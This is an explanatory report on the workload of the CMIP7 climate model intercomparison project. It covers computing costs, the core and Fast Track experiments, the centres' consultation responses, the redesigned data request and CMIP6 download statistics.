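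The European programme Destination Earth has a kilometre-scale model, with a far finer grid than most CMIP6 models. CMIP estimates that this model needs around 1.2 million core-hours per simulated year and costs roughly €25,000 to run for that year. That is about 90 times as many core-hours as the coarse HadGEM3 used. At that rate, simulating 1,000 years would cost about €25 million. CMIP describes this as a high-end configuration, so it is not a typical cost of taking part.

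CMIP's organisers control how many years their experiments require a centre to simulate, but the centre's choice of model determines how much computing each year takes. The Met Office would need almost 80% less computing to run the same experiments with the coarse version of HadGEM3 than with the finer one. If CMIP7 asked for fewer simulated years, centres could still use all the freed computing time to run their models on a finer grid.

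## The experiment list: from endorsed projects to a core with optional extensions

CMIP7's organisers lightened the load by changing how they handle experiments outside the mandatory core, which is slightly larger than before. For CMIP6, they endorsed whole MIPs and merged the MIPs' requests into one list. For CMIP7, they recommended 33 experiments from ten MIPs, made each one optional, and left the MIPs to run everything else on their own timetables.

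### How CMIP6 endorsed whole MIPs

The designers of CMIP6 had also set out to reduce the burden. Eyring, Bony and colleagues (2016), in *Overview of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project Phase 6 (CMIP6) experimental design*, reported that many centres could not consider contributing to all the experiments CMIP proposed. Some centres also complained that CMIP's schedule had begun to distort how they developed their models. The designers responded with what they called a more federated structure, in which separate committees organised the MIPs around the common core.

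The CMIP Panel, the group of scientists who design each phase, invited proposals for MIPs in April 2014. It judged the nearly 30 proposals it received against ten criteria and initially endorsed 21. A MIP had to sort its experiments into tiers and avoid overlap with other MIPs. More than one centre had to have already run each Tier 1 experiment, unless the experiment differed only slightly from an established one. The MIP's leaders also needed a plan for analysing the results and commitments from about eight centres to run all of its Tier 1 experiments.

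The panel could use these criteria to tell whether enough centres wanted a particular MIP, but it set no limit on the MIPs' combined requests. Four of the 21 MIPs only analysed output from other experiments. The other 17 proposed around 190 experiments totalling 40,000 simulated years, about half of them in Tier 1. Later counts put the number of experiments at about 300.

Nobody expected one centre to run all of this. At least ten centres said they intended to take part in each MIP. Across 17 MIPs, that is at least 170 statements of intent from some 40 centres, or about four per centre. Tier 1 averaged nearly 1,200 simulated years per MIP, so a centre that joined four average MIPs would have had to simulate about 4,700 years on top of the core. This estimate is rough, because the MIPs differed in size and the popular ones attracted many more than ten centres, but it suggests that a typical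 centre's obligations came to about a seventh of the full list.

### Why a voluntary list looked compulsory

Centres nevertheless saw the consolidated list as a "monolithic request", in the words of Dunne and colleagues, and the way it was put together gave them some reason to see it that way.

Under CMIP's rules, a centre could join a MIP only if it ran all of the MIP's Tier 1 experiments, even if it was interested in only one of them.

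The MIPs also shared one timetable. The organisers had to coordinate 22 of them with the delivery of the forcing datasets and a common data request, so it was hard for a centre to start some MIPs early and leave others until it had time. Because centres wanted their results in the IPCC's report, postponing an optional experiment could feel much like dropping it.

### The three layers of CMIP7

The DECK is still the condition for taking part in CMIP. Around it, the organisers separated two kinds of work that CMIP6 had combined.

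The Assessment Fast Track contains the experiments that climate assessments and climate services need soonest. A centre can pick single experiments from it, so it no longer has to commit to a MIP's whole top tier to contribute one run. CMIP's *Consultation* (2024), a briefing for modelling centres, stresses that the organisers selected the experiments by how soon they are needed, not by their scientific importance.

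Everything else belongs to the community MIPs, which the panel no longer endorses. Their leaders can register a MIP, ask the panel for comments and use CMIP's forcing datasets, data standards and archive, but they set their own dates. A centre can join a community MIP without running any Fast Track experiments.

For example, the experiments of the Paleoclimate Modelling Intercomparison Project (PMIP), which simulates climates of the distant past, are split between the Fast Track and the community MIP. PAGES, an international network for research on past climates, reported that PMIP's usual long simulations were not feasible on the Fast Track's timetable, so centres will run them later as part of the community MIP. The Fast Track includes only a 100-year experiment in which modellers abruptly switch the model to the orbit and greenhouse gases of 127,000 years ago, to see whether it loses its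 Arctic summer sea ice.

The 100-year version of the experiment may be too short to capture some of the science. The CMIP International Project Office's *Fast Track v1 survey analysis* (2024) reports that one centre had tried the experiment and found that the change in maximum sea ice extent took several centuries to show up reliably. The centre argued against stopping at 100 years, but the organisers kept that length.

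A task team drew up the first version of the Fast Track in September 2023. CMIP's parent working group approved the final selection in March 2024, after two rounds of consultation. The organisers first called it the AR7 Fast Track, after the IPCC's seventh assessment report. They later changed the name to reflect the Fast Track's use in other assessments, including national ones (CMIP, 2025).

Ending endorsement took most requests off the central list, but researchers kept making them. By February 2024, 28 MIPs had registered, compared with the 22 that CMIP6 eventually endorsed. The panel encourages MIPs to avoid duplication and consider their carbon footprint, but it can no longer withhold endorsement. Centres can spread the work over more years if they are willing to decline invitations. In 2024, one centre told the organisers that it was unsure how the growing list of community MIPs would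 develop, and asked for more coordination between those MIPs and the Fast Track.

### The core did not shrink

The minimum experiment lengths that Eyring and colleagues set for CMIP6, and Dunne and colleagues set for CMIP7, add up as follows, counting one run of each experiment.

| Experiment | CMIP6 (simulated years) | CMIP7 (simulated years) |
|---|---|---|
| *amip* | 36 | 43 |
| *piControl* | 500 | 400 |
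| *abrupt-4xCO2* | 150 | 300 |
| *1pctCO2* | 150 | 150 |
| *historical* | 165 | 172 |
| Three fixed-sea-surface experiments | not required | 90 |
| Total | 1,001 | 1,155 |
| Total with the coupled model | 965 | 1,022 |

CMIP7 moves the historical run into the DECK. CMIP6 already required this run from every model, but under a separate heading. The run is now seven years longer because the historical period ends in 2021 instead of 2014.

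The fixed-sea-surface experiments are new requirements. CMIP6 strongly encouraged centres to run such experiments but did not require them. Modellers hold the sea surface and sea ice at pre-industrial conditions, change the composition of the atmosphere, and measure the effective radiative forcing, which is how far the balance between incoming and outgoing energy shifts.

The first of the three runs is a baseline, the second has present-day human influences, and the third has four times the pre-industrial carbon dioxide. Researchers can use them to separate two reasons why models warm by different amounts. The same rise in carbon dioxide may disturb the energy balance more in one model than in another, or one model may respond more strongly to the same disturbance. Each run simulates 30 years and needs only the atmospheric part of the model, so the runs take little computing time.

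The largest increase is in *abrupt-4xCO2*, which doubles from 150 to 300 years because 150 years are too few to estimate reliably how much a model eventually warms. The control run became shorter. Dunne and colleagues recommend running it for at least 100 years before other experiments branch off, after which it has to continue for as long as the longest of them. Because *abrupt-4xCO2* lasts 300 years, the control run needs at least 400.

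It isn't entirely clear whether the extra 150 years of *abrupt-4xCO2* are compulsory. Dunne and colleagues list 300 years in their overview of the DECK but only recommend the extension elsewhere in the paper. A centre that stopped at 150 would simulate 1,005 years in total, almost exactly the CMIP6 figure, and its coupled years would fall to 872. A centre that ran the full 300 would simulate 57 more coupled years than CMIP6 required, which would take the Met Office's coarse HadGEM3 about two weeks. Neither version of the core therefore changes a centre's workload much.

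The core is larger for models that can calculate carbon dioxide from emissions. A centre that runs such a model both with prescribed concentrations and with emissions needs a second control run and a second historical run. At the lengths in the table, these add 572 simulated years in CMIP7 and would have added 665 in CMIP6, which had a similar rule.

The panel turned down several requests to expand the DECK further. It rejected a special set of core experiments for Earth system models because many of these models could not yet hold a stable control run. It left out an ocean-only experiment, which supporters wanted beside *amip*, because the dataset that drove it was being discontinued. A land-only experiment that takes little computing also needed new input data and went into the Fast Track instead. The panel was open to adding both experiments later. It also refused to create a smaller core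 for high-resolution models, so the centres whose models need the most computing have to run the whole DECK.

Eyring and colleagues had expected the DECK to change little, though they said more experiments might be added once they became routine. They argued that the DECK adds little to a centre's workload, because centres already run it when they develop a model. That is plausible for a 30-year atmospheric run, but less so for a control run of several centuries with a model that takes two days to simulate one year.

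### Adding up the Fast Track

Dunne and colleagues give a minimum length for each Fast Track experiment but no total. Without the scenario extensions, the minimums add up to 6,136 simulated years. The last column covers atmosphere-only and land-only runs, which usually take much less computing than coupled runs.

| MIP | Subject | Coupled years | Cheaper years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AerChemMIP | Aerosols and air chemistry | 1,032 | 732 |
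| DAMIP | Causes of past climate change | 1,548 | 0 |
| CFMIP | Cloud feedbacks | 600 | 196 |
| C4MIP | Carbon cycle | 600 | 0 |
| RFMIP | Radiative forcing | 0 | 532 |
| ScenarioMIP | Future scenarios | 474 | 0 |
| LMIP | Land surface | 0 | 172 |
| DCPP | Predictions for the next decade | 100 | 0 |
| PMIP | Past climates | 100 | 0 |
| GeoMIP | Deliberate cooling of the climate | 50 | 0 |
| Total | | 4,504 | 1,632 |

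AerChemMIP and DAMIP account for more than half of the total. The six future scenarios, at 79 years each, make up only 8%.

More than a third of the 6,136 years come from extra ensemble members. DAMIP, for example, requires three members of each experiment. If centres ran only one member of each AerChemMIP and DAMIP experiment, the total would fall to 3,928 years.

Some entries in the list are doubtful. The largest is an AerChemMIP run of the historical period without the rise in aerosols and related pollutants. Dunne and colleagues count it six times without explaining why, though the organisers' earlier proposals had asked for three members. With three, the total would be 5,620.

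Two variants of the future scenarios are also hard to classify. Dunne and colleagues mark the variants' 474 years as runs with a prescribed sea surface, yet list a coupled model as necessary for them. If these runs are coupled, the coupled total rises to 4,978 years and the total for runs that need less computing falls to 1,158.

CMIP's guidance pages now list seven scenarios instead of six and leave out the prediction experiment. If the additional scenario is as long as the others, the total simulation length stays almost the same.

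Some work is missing from the total:

- Centres may extend the scenarios beyond 2100, by between 50 and 400 years each. Extending all six would add between 300 and 2,400 years.
- DAMIP's experiments need at least three historical runs for comparison, while the DECK includes only one. The other two add 344 years.
- Before a centre can predict the next decade, it has to test its model on past decades. One centre estimated that with a new model and ten ensemble members, these tests would take 6,200 simulated years, more than the whole Fast Track.

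The core and the Fast Track together come to 7,291 simulated years. The Fast Track is less than a third the size of the CMIP6 MIPs' combined Tier 1, which came to about 20,000 years. That comparison overstates how much each centre's workload has fallen, since hardly any centre would have tried to run all of Tier 1. By the rough estimate above, an average centre in CMIP6 took on about 5,700 years, including the core. A centre that ran the whole Fast Track would simulate more years than that, although some of them would need less computing.

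In both consultations, the organisers made a comparison more favourable to the Fast Track, with the 60,000 simulated years that the Met Office contributed to CMIP6. But the Met Office ran several models for CMIP6, while the organisers' figures for the Fast Track assume a single model and the minimum number of ensemble members. A centre as ambitious as the Met Office would again simulate far more than the minimum.

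### How many years the centres would accept

The organisers put the first proposal to the modelling centres in late 2023 and a revised one in early 2024. CMIP's *Consultation* (2023) gave the first proposal's size as 8,338 simulated years, including the core. The revised proposal came to 7,478. Almost all the reduction was in AerChemMIP, which cut its experiments on single pollutants and gases from 17 to six.

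All 25 centres that replied in the first round planned to take part in CMIP7 and to run the future scenarios. The other experiments each attracted between 11 and 19 centres. One centre said it would prioritise the DECK, the historical run and the scenarios if it ran short of time.

The survey also asked how many simulated years centres considered realistic for the Fast Track. The 25 centres gave 26 answers, of which at most nine chose the highest range, 5,000 to 10,000 years. Those who chose "other" said it was too early to tell or asked the panel to keep the number as low as possible. Most centres were therefore unwilling to commit to 5,000 years or more, although the proposal they were considering was for over 8,000.

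The final list still exceeds that limit. It was unclear from the question whether to include the core, but the total is above 5,000 years either way. Without the core, the Fast Track drops to about 4,500 years if only coupled runs are counted, but the question gave no reason to leave out the other runs, which need less computing.

A centre with a limit of 5,000 years could run the core and the six scenarios, which take 1,629 years, and use the remaining 3,371 to run about 60% of the rest of the Fast Track. This is close to what the centres planned. On average, just under 16 of the 25, or about 63%, intended to run each experiment other than the scenarios.

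The number of simulated years measures only part of the work. One centre pointed out that the staff effort an experiment needs can range from minimal to prohibitive, whatever its length. Other centres had doubts about experiments that required interactive chemistry, which slows a model down. A short experiment that is new to a centre may be harder to fit in than another 172 simulated years of a familiar one.

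In the second round, the CMIP International Project Office asked 28 centres whether the panel should reduce the number of experiments. Eight said yes, eleven said no but wanted continuing guidance, and the other nine either said no or gave a different answer. Most centres in the first round had been unwilling to accept 5,000 years, but fewer than a third in the second round supported cutting experiments.

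The revised proposal was about 10% smaller, but that probably isn't the main reason. Several comments suggest that centres expected to choose experiments from the list, so a centre could think 7,000 simulated years too many to run itself and still not mind a list of that length. One commenter said that groups could run selected experiments without committing to all of them, so there was no need to shorten the list. Another expected to run only the DECK and the scenarios on the Fast Track's schedule, and said the number of simulated years was therefore not a big issue.

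The eight centres that wanted cuts had little effect on the final list. They and others who favoured a reduction proposed removing seven experiments or groups of experiments. Two are absent from the final list: a carbon cycle experiment that its own MIP had already withdrawn, and a set of vegetation experiments that the panel had considered immature from the start. The other five, including the 127,000-year experiment, stayed in. Some centres had also asked for fewer scenarios, but the number rose from five to six.

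The total probably rose slightly after the second round, from 6,978 years to 7,291. Both figures exclude a second control run of 500 years for models driven by emissions, which the organisers included in their total of 7,478 for the revised proposal. The main cause of the increase was the decision to run three experiments with abrupt changes in carbon dioxide, one in the DECK and two in CFMIP, for 300 years instead of 150. This added 450 years, while other MIPs became smaller.

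In a parallel survey open to the whole community, not just the centres, some respondents asked for experiments on ice sheets, land use and the removal of carbon dioxide from the air. Others wanted the Fast Track kept small so that centres would still have resources for community MIPs, according to the CMIP International Project Office. There had been the same pressure to add experiments in CMIP6, but now a panel could refuse a single experiment without rejecting the MIP behind it.

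### Dividing the experiments among centres

One centre objected in the first round that making the experiments optional would not solve the problem. The organisers acknowledged that not every model would run every experiment, but the centre argued that the organisers' attempt to keep the list manageable still implied that "most models will attempt most experiments".

The centres' plans partly support this. In the second round, each centre rated how likely it was to run experiments from each of the ten MIPs by the end of 2026. Fifteen of the 28 centres thought they were likely or very likely to run experiments from at least six MIPs, and two expected to contribute to all ten. But six expected to contribute to only one, so they did feel free to decline the other nine.

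The centre that raised the objection proposed making the list longer and setting a target number of models for each experiment. Centres could then concentrate on what suited their model and interests, such as the carbon cycle or the ocean. It also asked whether CMIP could coordinate these choices, so that centres shared the computing and each experiment still had enough models.

Suppose that 27 centres all run the core and the six scenarios, and that every other Fast Track experiment needs only ten models, the number of centres each CMIP6 MIP could count on at the outset. The average centre would then simulate about 3,700 years instead of 7,291. That is within the limit most centres seemed to have in mind, and the reduction would be largest for centres that now attempt nearly everything.

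The ten models are hard to choose because many climate models share code, and ten closely related models would provide less information about the uncertainty than ten independent ones. One suggestion in the second round was to choose models by family, by climate sensitivity or by what they can simulate. Centres would first say which experiments they wanted to run and which they would run only if needed.

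Some experiments also have to be run with the same model. DAMIP's aerosol experiment shows how much a model cools in response to past aerosols, and a matching RFMIP experiment measures the forcing that caused the cooling. If different models ran the two experiments, researchers couldn't relate the cooling to the forcing in any one model. CMIP would therefore have to allocate related experiments as a group, which would make it harder to divide the work evenly.

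CMIP also has no authority to assign experiments. It doesn't fund the centres, and their national funders have different priorities. One centre said much of its CMIP7 work depended on external projects that it hadn't yet secured money for. INPE, Brazil's National Institute for Space Research, suggested another form of sharing, in which other centres would give it time on their supercomputers so that it could run more experiments.

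Another centre thought the Fast Track was already too centralised. It called the plan a step away from CMIP6's sensible decision to let the MIPs organise themselves, and predicted that it would please no one. It wanted each MIP to name a few of its own runs as "Tier 0", to be completed and published first. IPCC authors could then use whatever was available. This would restore the MIPs' independence, but it would also bring back CMIP6's weakness, which was that each MIP decided for itself what was urgent and nobody was responsible for the total.

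CMIP adopted neither proposal. Dunne and colleagues leave the choice of experiments to each centre, but strongly encourage centres to run the scenarios in a set order. The highest-emission scenario and the one that limits warming most quickly come first, because these two span the range of likely futures. If a centre runs out of time after two scenarios, its results can still be compared with those of every other centre that followed the same order.

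## The data request and the work of preparing output

Once a centre has chosen its experiments, its staff have to decide what output to save before each run starts, because a climate model calculates far more numbers than anyone could store. The data request lists which variables CMIP's users want, from which experiments, and in what format.

The CMIP data request grew from about 30 variables in the first two phases to 143 in CMIP3, 986 in CMIP5 and 2,063 in CMIP6, according to *CMIP7 Data Request* (Mackallah, Juckes and colleagues, 2026). The CMIP7 request has 1,968, only slightly fewer than CMIP6. The bigger change is in how centres choose variables from the list.

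### How the CMIP6 request was built

In the 1990s, the data request for the Atmospheric Model Intercomparison Project fitted into one text table of 31 monthly averages. CMIP5's request was much longer but was still essentially a list. Juckes, Taylor and colleagues (2020) explain in *The CMIP6 Data Request (DREQ, version 01.00.31)* that a list no longer worked for CMIP6 because the organisers wanted a different selection of variables from each experiment, so a database was built instead.

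The database starts from about 1,200 physical quantities, such as the air temperature near the surface. A variable combines one of these quantities with a frequency, a region or set of heights, and a method of averaging. Near-surface air temperature alone appears in ten variables, which range from monthly means to values saved more than once an hour. Juckes and colleagues counted 2,068 variables in all. Each MIP gave every variable it wanted a priority from 1 (highest) to 3, which produced 6,423 separate entries.

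The organisers also linked the 2,068 variables to 273 experiments and 93 scientific objectives, so that a centre could see what each variable was for. This made about 52.5 million combinations of variable, experiment and objective possible. The request used more than 350,000 of them, less than 1%, and the organisers bundled these into 411 groups. On average, MIPs requested about a quarter of all variables (roughly 500) from each experiment, but about 80% (some 1,650) from the historical run.

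A centre could reduce the output it had to prepare by supporting fewer MIPs, supporting only some of a MIP's objectives, or leaving out priority 2 and 3 variables. For each MIP it joined, it had to supply at least the priority 1 variables for one objective.

MIPs sometimes gave the same variable different priorities, which made the priorities less helpful. Two MIPs gave northward surface wind stress priority 1, while the MIP on decadal prediction gave it priority 3. A centre that supported all three had to treat the variable as priority 1, so joining another MIP could raise a variable's priority but never lower it.

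### What the overlap between MIPs added

No single MIP asked for more than 900 variables, but the lists from CMIP and all the MIPs had about 9,700 entries in total. Merging them removed many duplicates and left about 2,000 variables. Without common definitions, a centre might have had to save several slightly different versions of the same quantity.

But the overlap also increased the output that MIPs wanted from each experiment, because each MIP could request data from experiments that others had designed. C4MIP, which studies the carbon cycle, designed two top-tier experiments and wanted output from 35. An advisory board on climate impacts and services designed none but requested 477 variables and used output from 43 top-tier experiments. Demand was highest for the experiments that every centre had to run.

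The list of variables was long mainly because the MIPs were specialised. More than half of the variables had only one entry in the database, which suggests that only one MIP had asked for them. For example, the request included 91 carbon flows, with separate variables for the respiration of roots, stems and leaves. A centre not interested in the carbon cycle could ignore most of these, so a long list of specialist variables was less of a burden than several hundred requests for the historical run.

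Juckes and colleagues recommended that future MIPs state early how many simulated years and how much storage they would need, so that the people compiling the request could check it against those limits. CMIP6's software gave only rough estimates of data volumes, partly because centres often didn't know at the planning stage how fine their model's grid would be.

### One variable from the model to the archive

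Monthly near-surface air temperature, which CMIP calls *tas*, is among the simplest variables. Before the run, staff look up its definition (the mean over each grid cell and month, two metres above the surface, in kelvin) and set the model to save it. After the run, the conversion program changes names and units where necessary.

Once someone has set up the conversion of near-surface air temperature (*tas*), it runs with little attention. Some other variables need more thought. For example, to supply the precipitation that falls on crops, a modeller must average over only the part of each grid cell where crops grow, and also supply the crop area.

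Carbon flows often cause confusion because they can be given as the mass of carbon or the mass of carbon dioxide. The carbon dioxide figure is 3.7 times the carbon figure, but both are in kilograms per square metre per second. Some researchers wanted to write "kg C" for carbon, but the rules for units don't allow it, so only the variable's title shows which mass is meant.

Each file also needs metadata, the labels that record the model, experiment, variable, grid and much else. The labels have to come from agreed vocabularies. If a quantity is new, researchers first have to agree on its name with the volunteers who maintain the Climate and Forecast conventions, a naming standard used well beyond CMIP. For CMIP6, researchers proposed 552 names and the volunteers accepted 349. Many of the others were unnecessary because existing terms could be used instead.

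The automatic checks that come next can cover the labels and also test whether the values fall within a plausible range. A range test catches a temperature in Celsius labelled as kelvin or a flow with the wrong sign, but it misses errors that produce plausible values. Many of the high relative humidities in the CMIP5 archive, for instance, were probably processing errors. A relative humidity of 140% is possible in principle at a single place and moment, but the archived values were averages over time and whole grid cells. For CMIP6, the organisers suggested an upper limit of 100.001% for relative humidity, but they had no suitable limits for many newer variables.

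Users also downloaded 782,830 files with invalid labels, about 1,000 TB in all, according to *CMIP6 data usage*, a March 2026 preprint by Lavoie, Carreric and colleagues. One error was filing sea surface temperature with the atmospheric variables. Research groups wrote their own programs to repair such files, so many people solved the same problem separately.

The data request may change after a centre has started work. Juckes and colleagues acknowledge that frequent updates caused "significant delays and inconvenience" for centres trying to begin their simulations. Most of the updates corrected errors and ambiguities in what the MIPs had specified. If a change affects only a label, staff can convert the raw output again, provided they kept it. If a MIP adds a variable that the model didn't save, the centre has to repeat the run or leave the variable out.

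CMIP7 has had similar corrections. Until June 2026, the request listed hourly near-surface temperature twice, as a land variable and as an atmospheric one. According to CMIP's release notes for version 1.2.2.4, the two were equivalent and the duplication caused a conflict in the archive's directory structure, so the organisers removed the land version. A centre that had already prepared its hourly data under the land label would have had to relabel the files.

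Much of the work of preparing output is the same for a 30-year run as for a 300-year one. Once a variable converts correctly, extra years mostly take computing time and storage. Shortening an experiment therefore saves little staff time, while dropping a difficult variable can save a lot. This fits the experience of the German centres, which named conversion as their bottleneck.

### What users downloaded

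Centres could stop preparing any variables that nobody used. Lavoie and colleagues looked for such variables in the ESGF's records of CMIP6 downloads made between January 2018 and January 2025. The records cover 236.7 million downloads from 19 data sites, about 41,000 TB in total, and give the number and size of downloads by variable, experiment, model and country.

The team first removed entries with invalid labels. For each variable, they then divided the volume users had downloaded by the volume available in the archive. A ratio of 1 means that users downloaded as much data as the archive held, though they may have downloaded some files many times and others never.

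Of the 2,062 variables on the official list, 167 were missing from the archive because no centre had published them. Another 84 were held only at sites the records don't cover. The ratio was below 1 for just over a quarter of the remaining 1,811. The median was 5 and the mean 21, which shows that a few variables were in far greater demand than the rest. The ratio for monthly eastward wind was 955. Monthly ocean temperature had the largest download volume, partly because its files cover many depths.

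Use was also concentrated in a few experiments. The DECK runs, historical runs and future scenarios dominated the downloads by both number and volume. The next four MIPs, on high-resolution models, aerosols, the causes of past climate change and decadal prediction, were each downloaded about a tenth as much. The remaining MIPs were downloaded even less. China and the United States accounted for 46% of all downloads.

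Lavoie and colleagues suggest that CMIP look more closely at the least used quarter of the variables and consider saving them less often or compressing them more, but they don't recommend dropping them. A quarter of the variables doesn't amount to a quarter of the archive's data, because centres published much more data for some variables than for others. For the archive as a whole, the preprint recommends a uniform way of dividing data into files, clearer instructions for citing datasets and more detailed usage statistics.

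### Why downloads are a poor measure of scientific value

The number of downloads depends heavily on how centres divide their files. For monthly *tas* in the historical run, the European model EC-Earth3 has 9,450 files, one for each year of each ensemble member. The American model CESM2 has 26, because most of its files cover decades or the whole period. EC-Earth3 provided about 17 times as much data but 363 times as many files, so if a researcher downloaded everything from both models, the download counts would suggest far more interest in EC-Earth3.

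Counting volume instead of files gives more weight to large variables. A map of grid-cell areas is tiny, but researchers need it to calculate a global mean correctly. Some users avoid hourly data because they can't store it, even if it would suit their question better.

The experiments that users downloaded most are also the ones that nearly every centre ran, so their popularity partly reflects how much data was available. Lavoie and colleagues could correct for this when they compared variables, but they lacked the statistics over time needed for a similar analysis of experiments.

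Many uses of the data never appear in the ESGF's download records. A national computing centre may download a dataset once and let hundreds of researchers work on its copy. In CMIP's 2022 survey, 38% of respondents said they used such shared facilities. A group may also use one download to make detailed regional projections, which local planners then use without visiting the ESGF.

Demand also differs between archives. The Copernicus Climate Change Service, a European provider that offers a small selection of CMIP6 data, doesn't include monthly ocean temperature. Its most popular model is ACCESS-CM2, possibly because the website lists it first. Users in the Global South tend to use Copernicus more than the ESGF, perhaps because it lets them select a region before downloading. A data request based only on ESGF downloads would give more weight to the needs of well-equipped institutions.

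Citation counts understate use because many authors don't cite the datasets they use. Lavoie and colleagues found only 35 citations for EC-Earth's data, although EC-Earth3 was the most downloaded model. Neither downloads nor citations can show whether a specialist variable that ten people downloaded settled an important question. Low use is a good reason to ask a MIP why it wants a variable before deciding whether to remove it.

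### How CMIP7's organisers rebuilt the request

In July 2023, the CMIP Panel approved a data request in three parts. The first is a core of baseline variables. *Baseline Climate Variables for Earth System Modelling* (Juckes, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) lists 135 of them, three more than the earlier draft. The list reflects what people used most in CMIP6. CMIP wants 97 of the variables from all experiments and ensemble members. The other 38 are daily or more frequent and take up more space, so CMIP requests them only where there is a clear case.

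The core set of variables is close to what at least one centre already submitted. The American E3SM project submitted around 130 variables per coupled simulation from the first two versions of its model.

The second and largest part of the request is "harmonised", which means that researchers from different fields agreed on it. Five teams compiled it, one each for the atmosphere, the Earth system, the ocean and sea ice, the land and land ice, and climate impacts and adaptation. They had 106 authors in total, from 25 countries. According to CMIP's page on the request, each team started from the CMIP6 variables, removed those with limited use and added others for new topics or new model capabilities. For each individual request, the team had to explain why the data was needed, who would use it and how.

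The teams organised the variables into 46 "Opportunities", each linking a scientific or practical purpose to the variables and experiments it needs. A centre chooses the Opportunities it wants to support, and software lists the variables for each experiment. Within an Opportunity, variables outside the core have high, medium or low priority. High-priority variables are essential to the work, and low-priority ones are speculative requests or data a centre may already have on tape.

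The teams also changed two technical rules that had caused extra work. To save space, CMIP6 often requested a variable for only part of an experiment. Many centres found this so awkward that they stored the variable for the whole run or not at all. Only five of the 46 Opportunities now include such requests.

The other change concerns the heights at which centres supply atmospheric data. CMIP6 had ten sets of pressure levels, and a centre often had to supply the same quantity on more than one. According to the version 1.2 notes (CMIP, 2025), the atmosphere team moved the daily and monthly data on two of the smaller sets to a common set of 19 levels. This more than doubles the size of the variables that had seven or eight levels. The change was probably still worthwhile, because many centres seem to have been shorter of staff time than of disk space, although the German centres ran short of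 both.

The third part, still in development, will let community MIPs add their own requests, subject only to technical checks, without the long process of agreeing them with other fields. As with the end of endorsement, the MIPs gain flexibility, but nobody will be responsible for keeping their combined requests small.

The institutions that the new process was meant to help also had to give experienced staff time to work on the request, without payment from CMIP. The organisers had planned three main releases, starting in September 2024. Version 1.0 came out on 22 November 2024, version 1.1 on 30 January 2025 and version 1.2, meant to be the last, on 1 April 2025. Seven more versions had followed by July 2026, mostly with technical corrections. One of them, in September 2025, contained so many errors that the organisers replaced it after four days.

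Three centres reached critical deadlines around the time of version 1.2.2 of the data request, in July 2025, and the request has been in production use since then. CMIP therefore didn't manage to freeze it before the first model ran, although one German participant had wanted it to. But the main contents have been stable since version 1.2, so later changes should rarely force a centre to repeat a run.

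### Whether the new request is smaller

Mackallah and colleagues compare the current version, 1.2.2.5, with the CMIP6 request. Their CMIP6 totals differ slightly from those of Juckes and colleagues, but not enough to matter here.

| | CMIP6 | CMIP7 |
|---|---|---|
| Physical quantities | 1,272 | 1,163 |
| Variables | 2,063 | 1,968 |
| Experiments | 294 | 98 |
| Objectives (CMIP6) or Opportunities (CMIP7) | 90 | 46 |

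The number of variables fell by 4.6% from CMIP6 to CMIP7. The real reduction is probably larger, because the CMIP7 total counts about 130 variables twice, once for the whole globe and once for the region south of 30° S. A centre that supplies the global version doesn't have to supply the southern one. Without these duplicates, the total is about 1,840, or 11% below CMIP6.

The number of experiments fell by two thirds, but this comparison is less useful because the CMIP7 request so far covers mainly the DECK and the Assessment Fast Track. Mackallah and colleagues expect the number to return to roughly its CMIP6 level if community MIPs can add their own experiments.

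The total changed little, but the list of variables changed a lot. Of the 1,968 variables, 530 are new, so the teams kept about 1,440 from CMIP6 and dropped about 625. Up to 130 of the new variables may be regional duplicates, which leaves at least about 400 others. The new variables matter more than the total to a centre that took part in CMIP6, because it already has working conversions for most of the old variables but has to set up each new one. Dropping an old variable that already worked saves little work.

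All variables also have new names. Monthly *tas*, which was *Amon.tas* in CMIP6, is now *atmos.tas.tavg-h2m-hxy-u.mon.glb*. The new name shows the variable's height and how it is averaged, which should prevent some confusion. The request gives both names so that centres can keep using their old software, but the published files must follow the new system.

In the consultations on the Fast Track, whose results appeared in 2024, 17 centres said they wanted the CMIP6 variables with a few additions. Six preferred a compact request, and none wanted an extensive one. The final request is close in size to what the 17 wanted, though it has more than a few additions. The six can come close to a compact request by supplying only the core variables and those for one or two Opportunities.

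Centres that had complained about the CMIP6 request still wanted most of it back, probably because stability mattered more to them than a shorter list. They had already set up those variables, and a new compact list could have meant starting again on some of them. A familiar list also lets researchers compare the new models with the old ones.

The work a centre saves will therefore depend on what it chooses to supply. A centre that supplied only the 97 smaller core variables would prepare about a fifth of the roughly 500 that MIPs requested from an average CMIP6 experiment. This comparison overstates the saving, since few centres supplied everything requested in CMIP6. In its guidance for modellers, CMIP suggests that those who would rather not choose support all 46 Opportunities, but the request is then about as long as it was in CMIP6.

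### Documentation and standard diagnostics

Two other measures are meant to reduce the work that accompanies the data. The first is Essential Model Documentation, a short description of a model's main features, such as its components and grids. It replaces the long CMIP6 forms, which many centres never completed. In the first round of consultation on the Fast Track, 23 of the 25 centres supported a minimal version, and four hours seemed a reasonable time to complete it.

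At four hours each, describing one model from each of the 25 centres would take 100 hours, or about two and a half weeks of one person's work. A centre with many versions of its model would need longer. IPSL, which had ten in CMIP6, would need a week if it had to describe each one from scratch. The shorter forms save this work for the centres, but users will have to look in published papers for details that the longer forms were meant to collect. They probably won't lose much, because few of them consulted the CMIP6 documentation.

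The second measure is the Rapid Evaluation Framework, which automatically runs a set of standard diagnostics on CMIP7 output. A diagnostic is a calculation that shows how a model behaves, for example how closely its rainfall matches observations. After earlier phases, many research groups did these basic comparisons separately, often with their own programs. With the framework, they can start from the same results, and a centre may notice a mistake in its data before others use the data.

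The framework works only with output already in the common format, so it doesn't reduce the work of conversion. It also needs particular variables, which the organisers grouped into a separate Opportunity. A centre that leaves some of them out will get an incomplete evaluation.

Better checks before publication may save more time overall, because a centre can correct an error once instead of leaving many users to repair it. Lavoie and colleagues expect the ESGF's new quality control system to prevent most of the labelling errors they found. Centres were still adjusting to the tools for preparing output well into the production phase. An update for modelling groups on 22 May 2026 covered model documentation, the conversion software and its tables, quality control and another release of the data request (CMIP, 2026).

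## Late inputs, the IPCC deadline and who should do the routine runs

A centre can't begin its main simulations until it has the forcing datasets. In CMIP6 many of these datasets arrived late, and the IPCC's timetable left little room for delay. CMIP7's organisers loosened the schedule, but the datasets were late again. Some climate scientists think a better schedule won't be enough, because research institutes shouldn't have to produce routine projections.

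### Why one late dataset delays every centre

The historical forcings for CMIP7 consist of twelve inputs, from greenhouse gas concentrations to population density. Few models need all of them, but modellers can't start a final run until they have every input their model needs. They could use an older version of a missing input, but then differences between their results and another centre's might come from the inputs rather than the models.

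The historical run branches off from the control run, and the future scenarios start where the historical run ends. An error in the data for 1850 can therefore affect the whole sequence, while an error in the data for 2050 affects only the scenarios.

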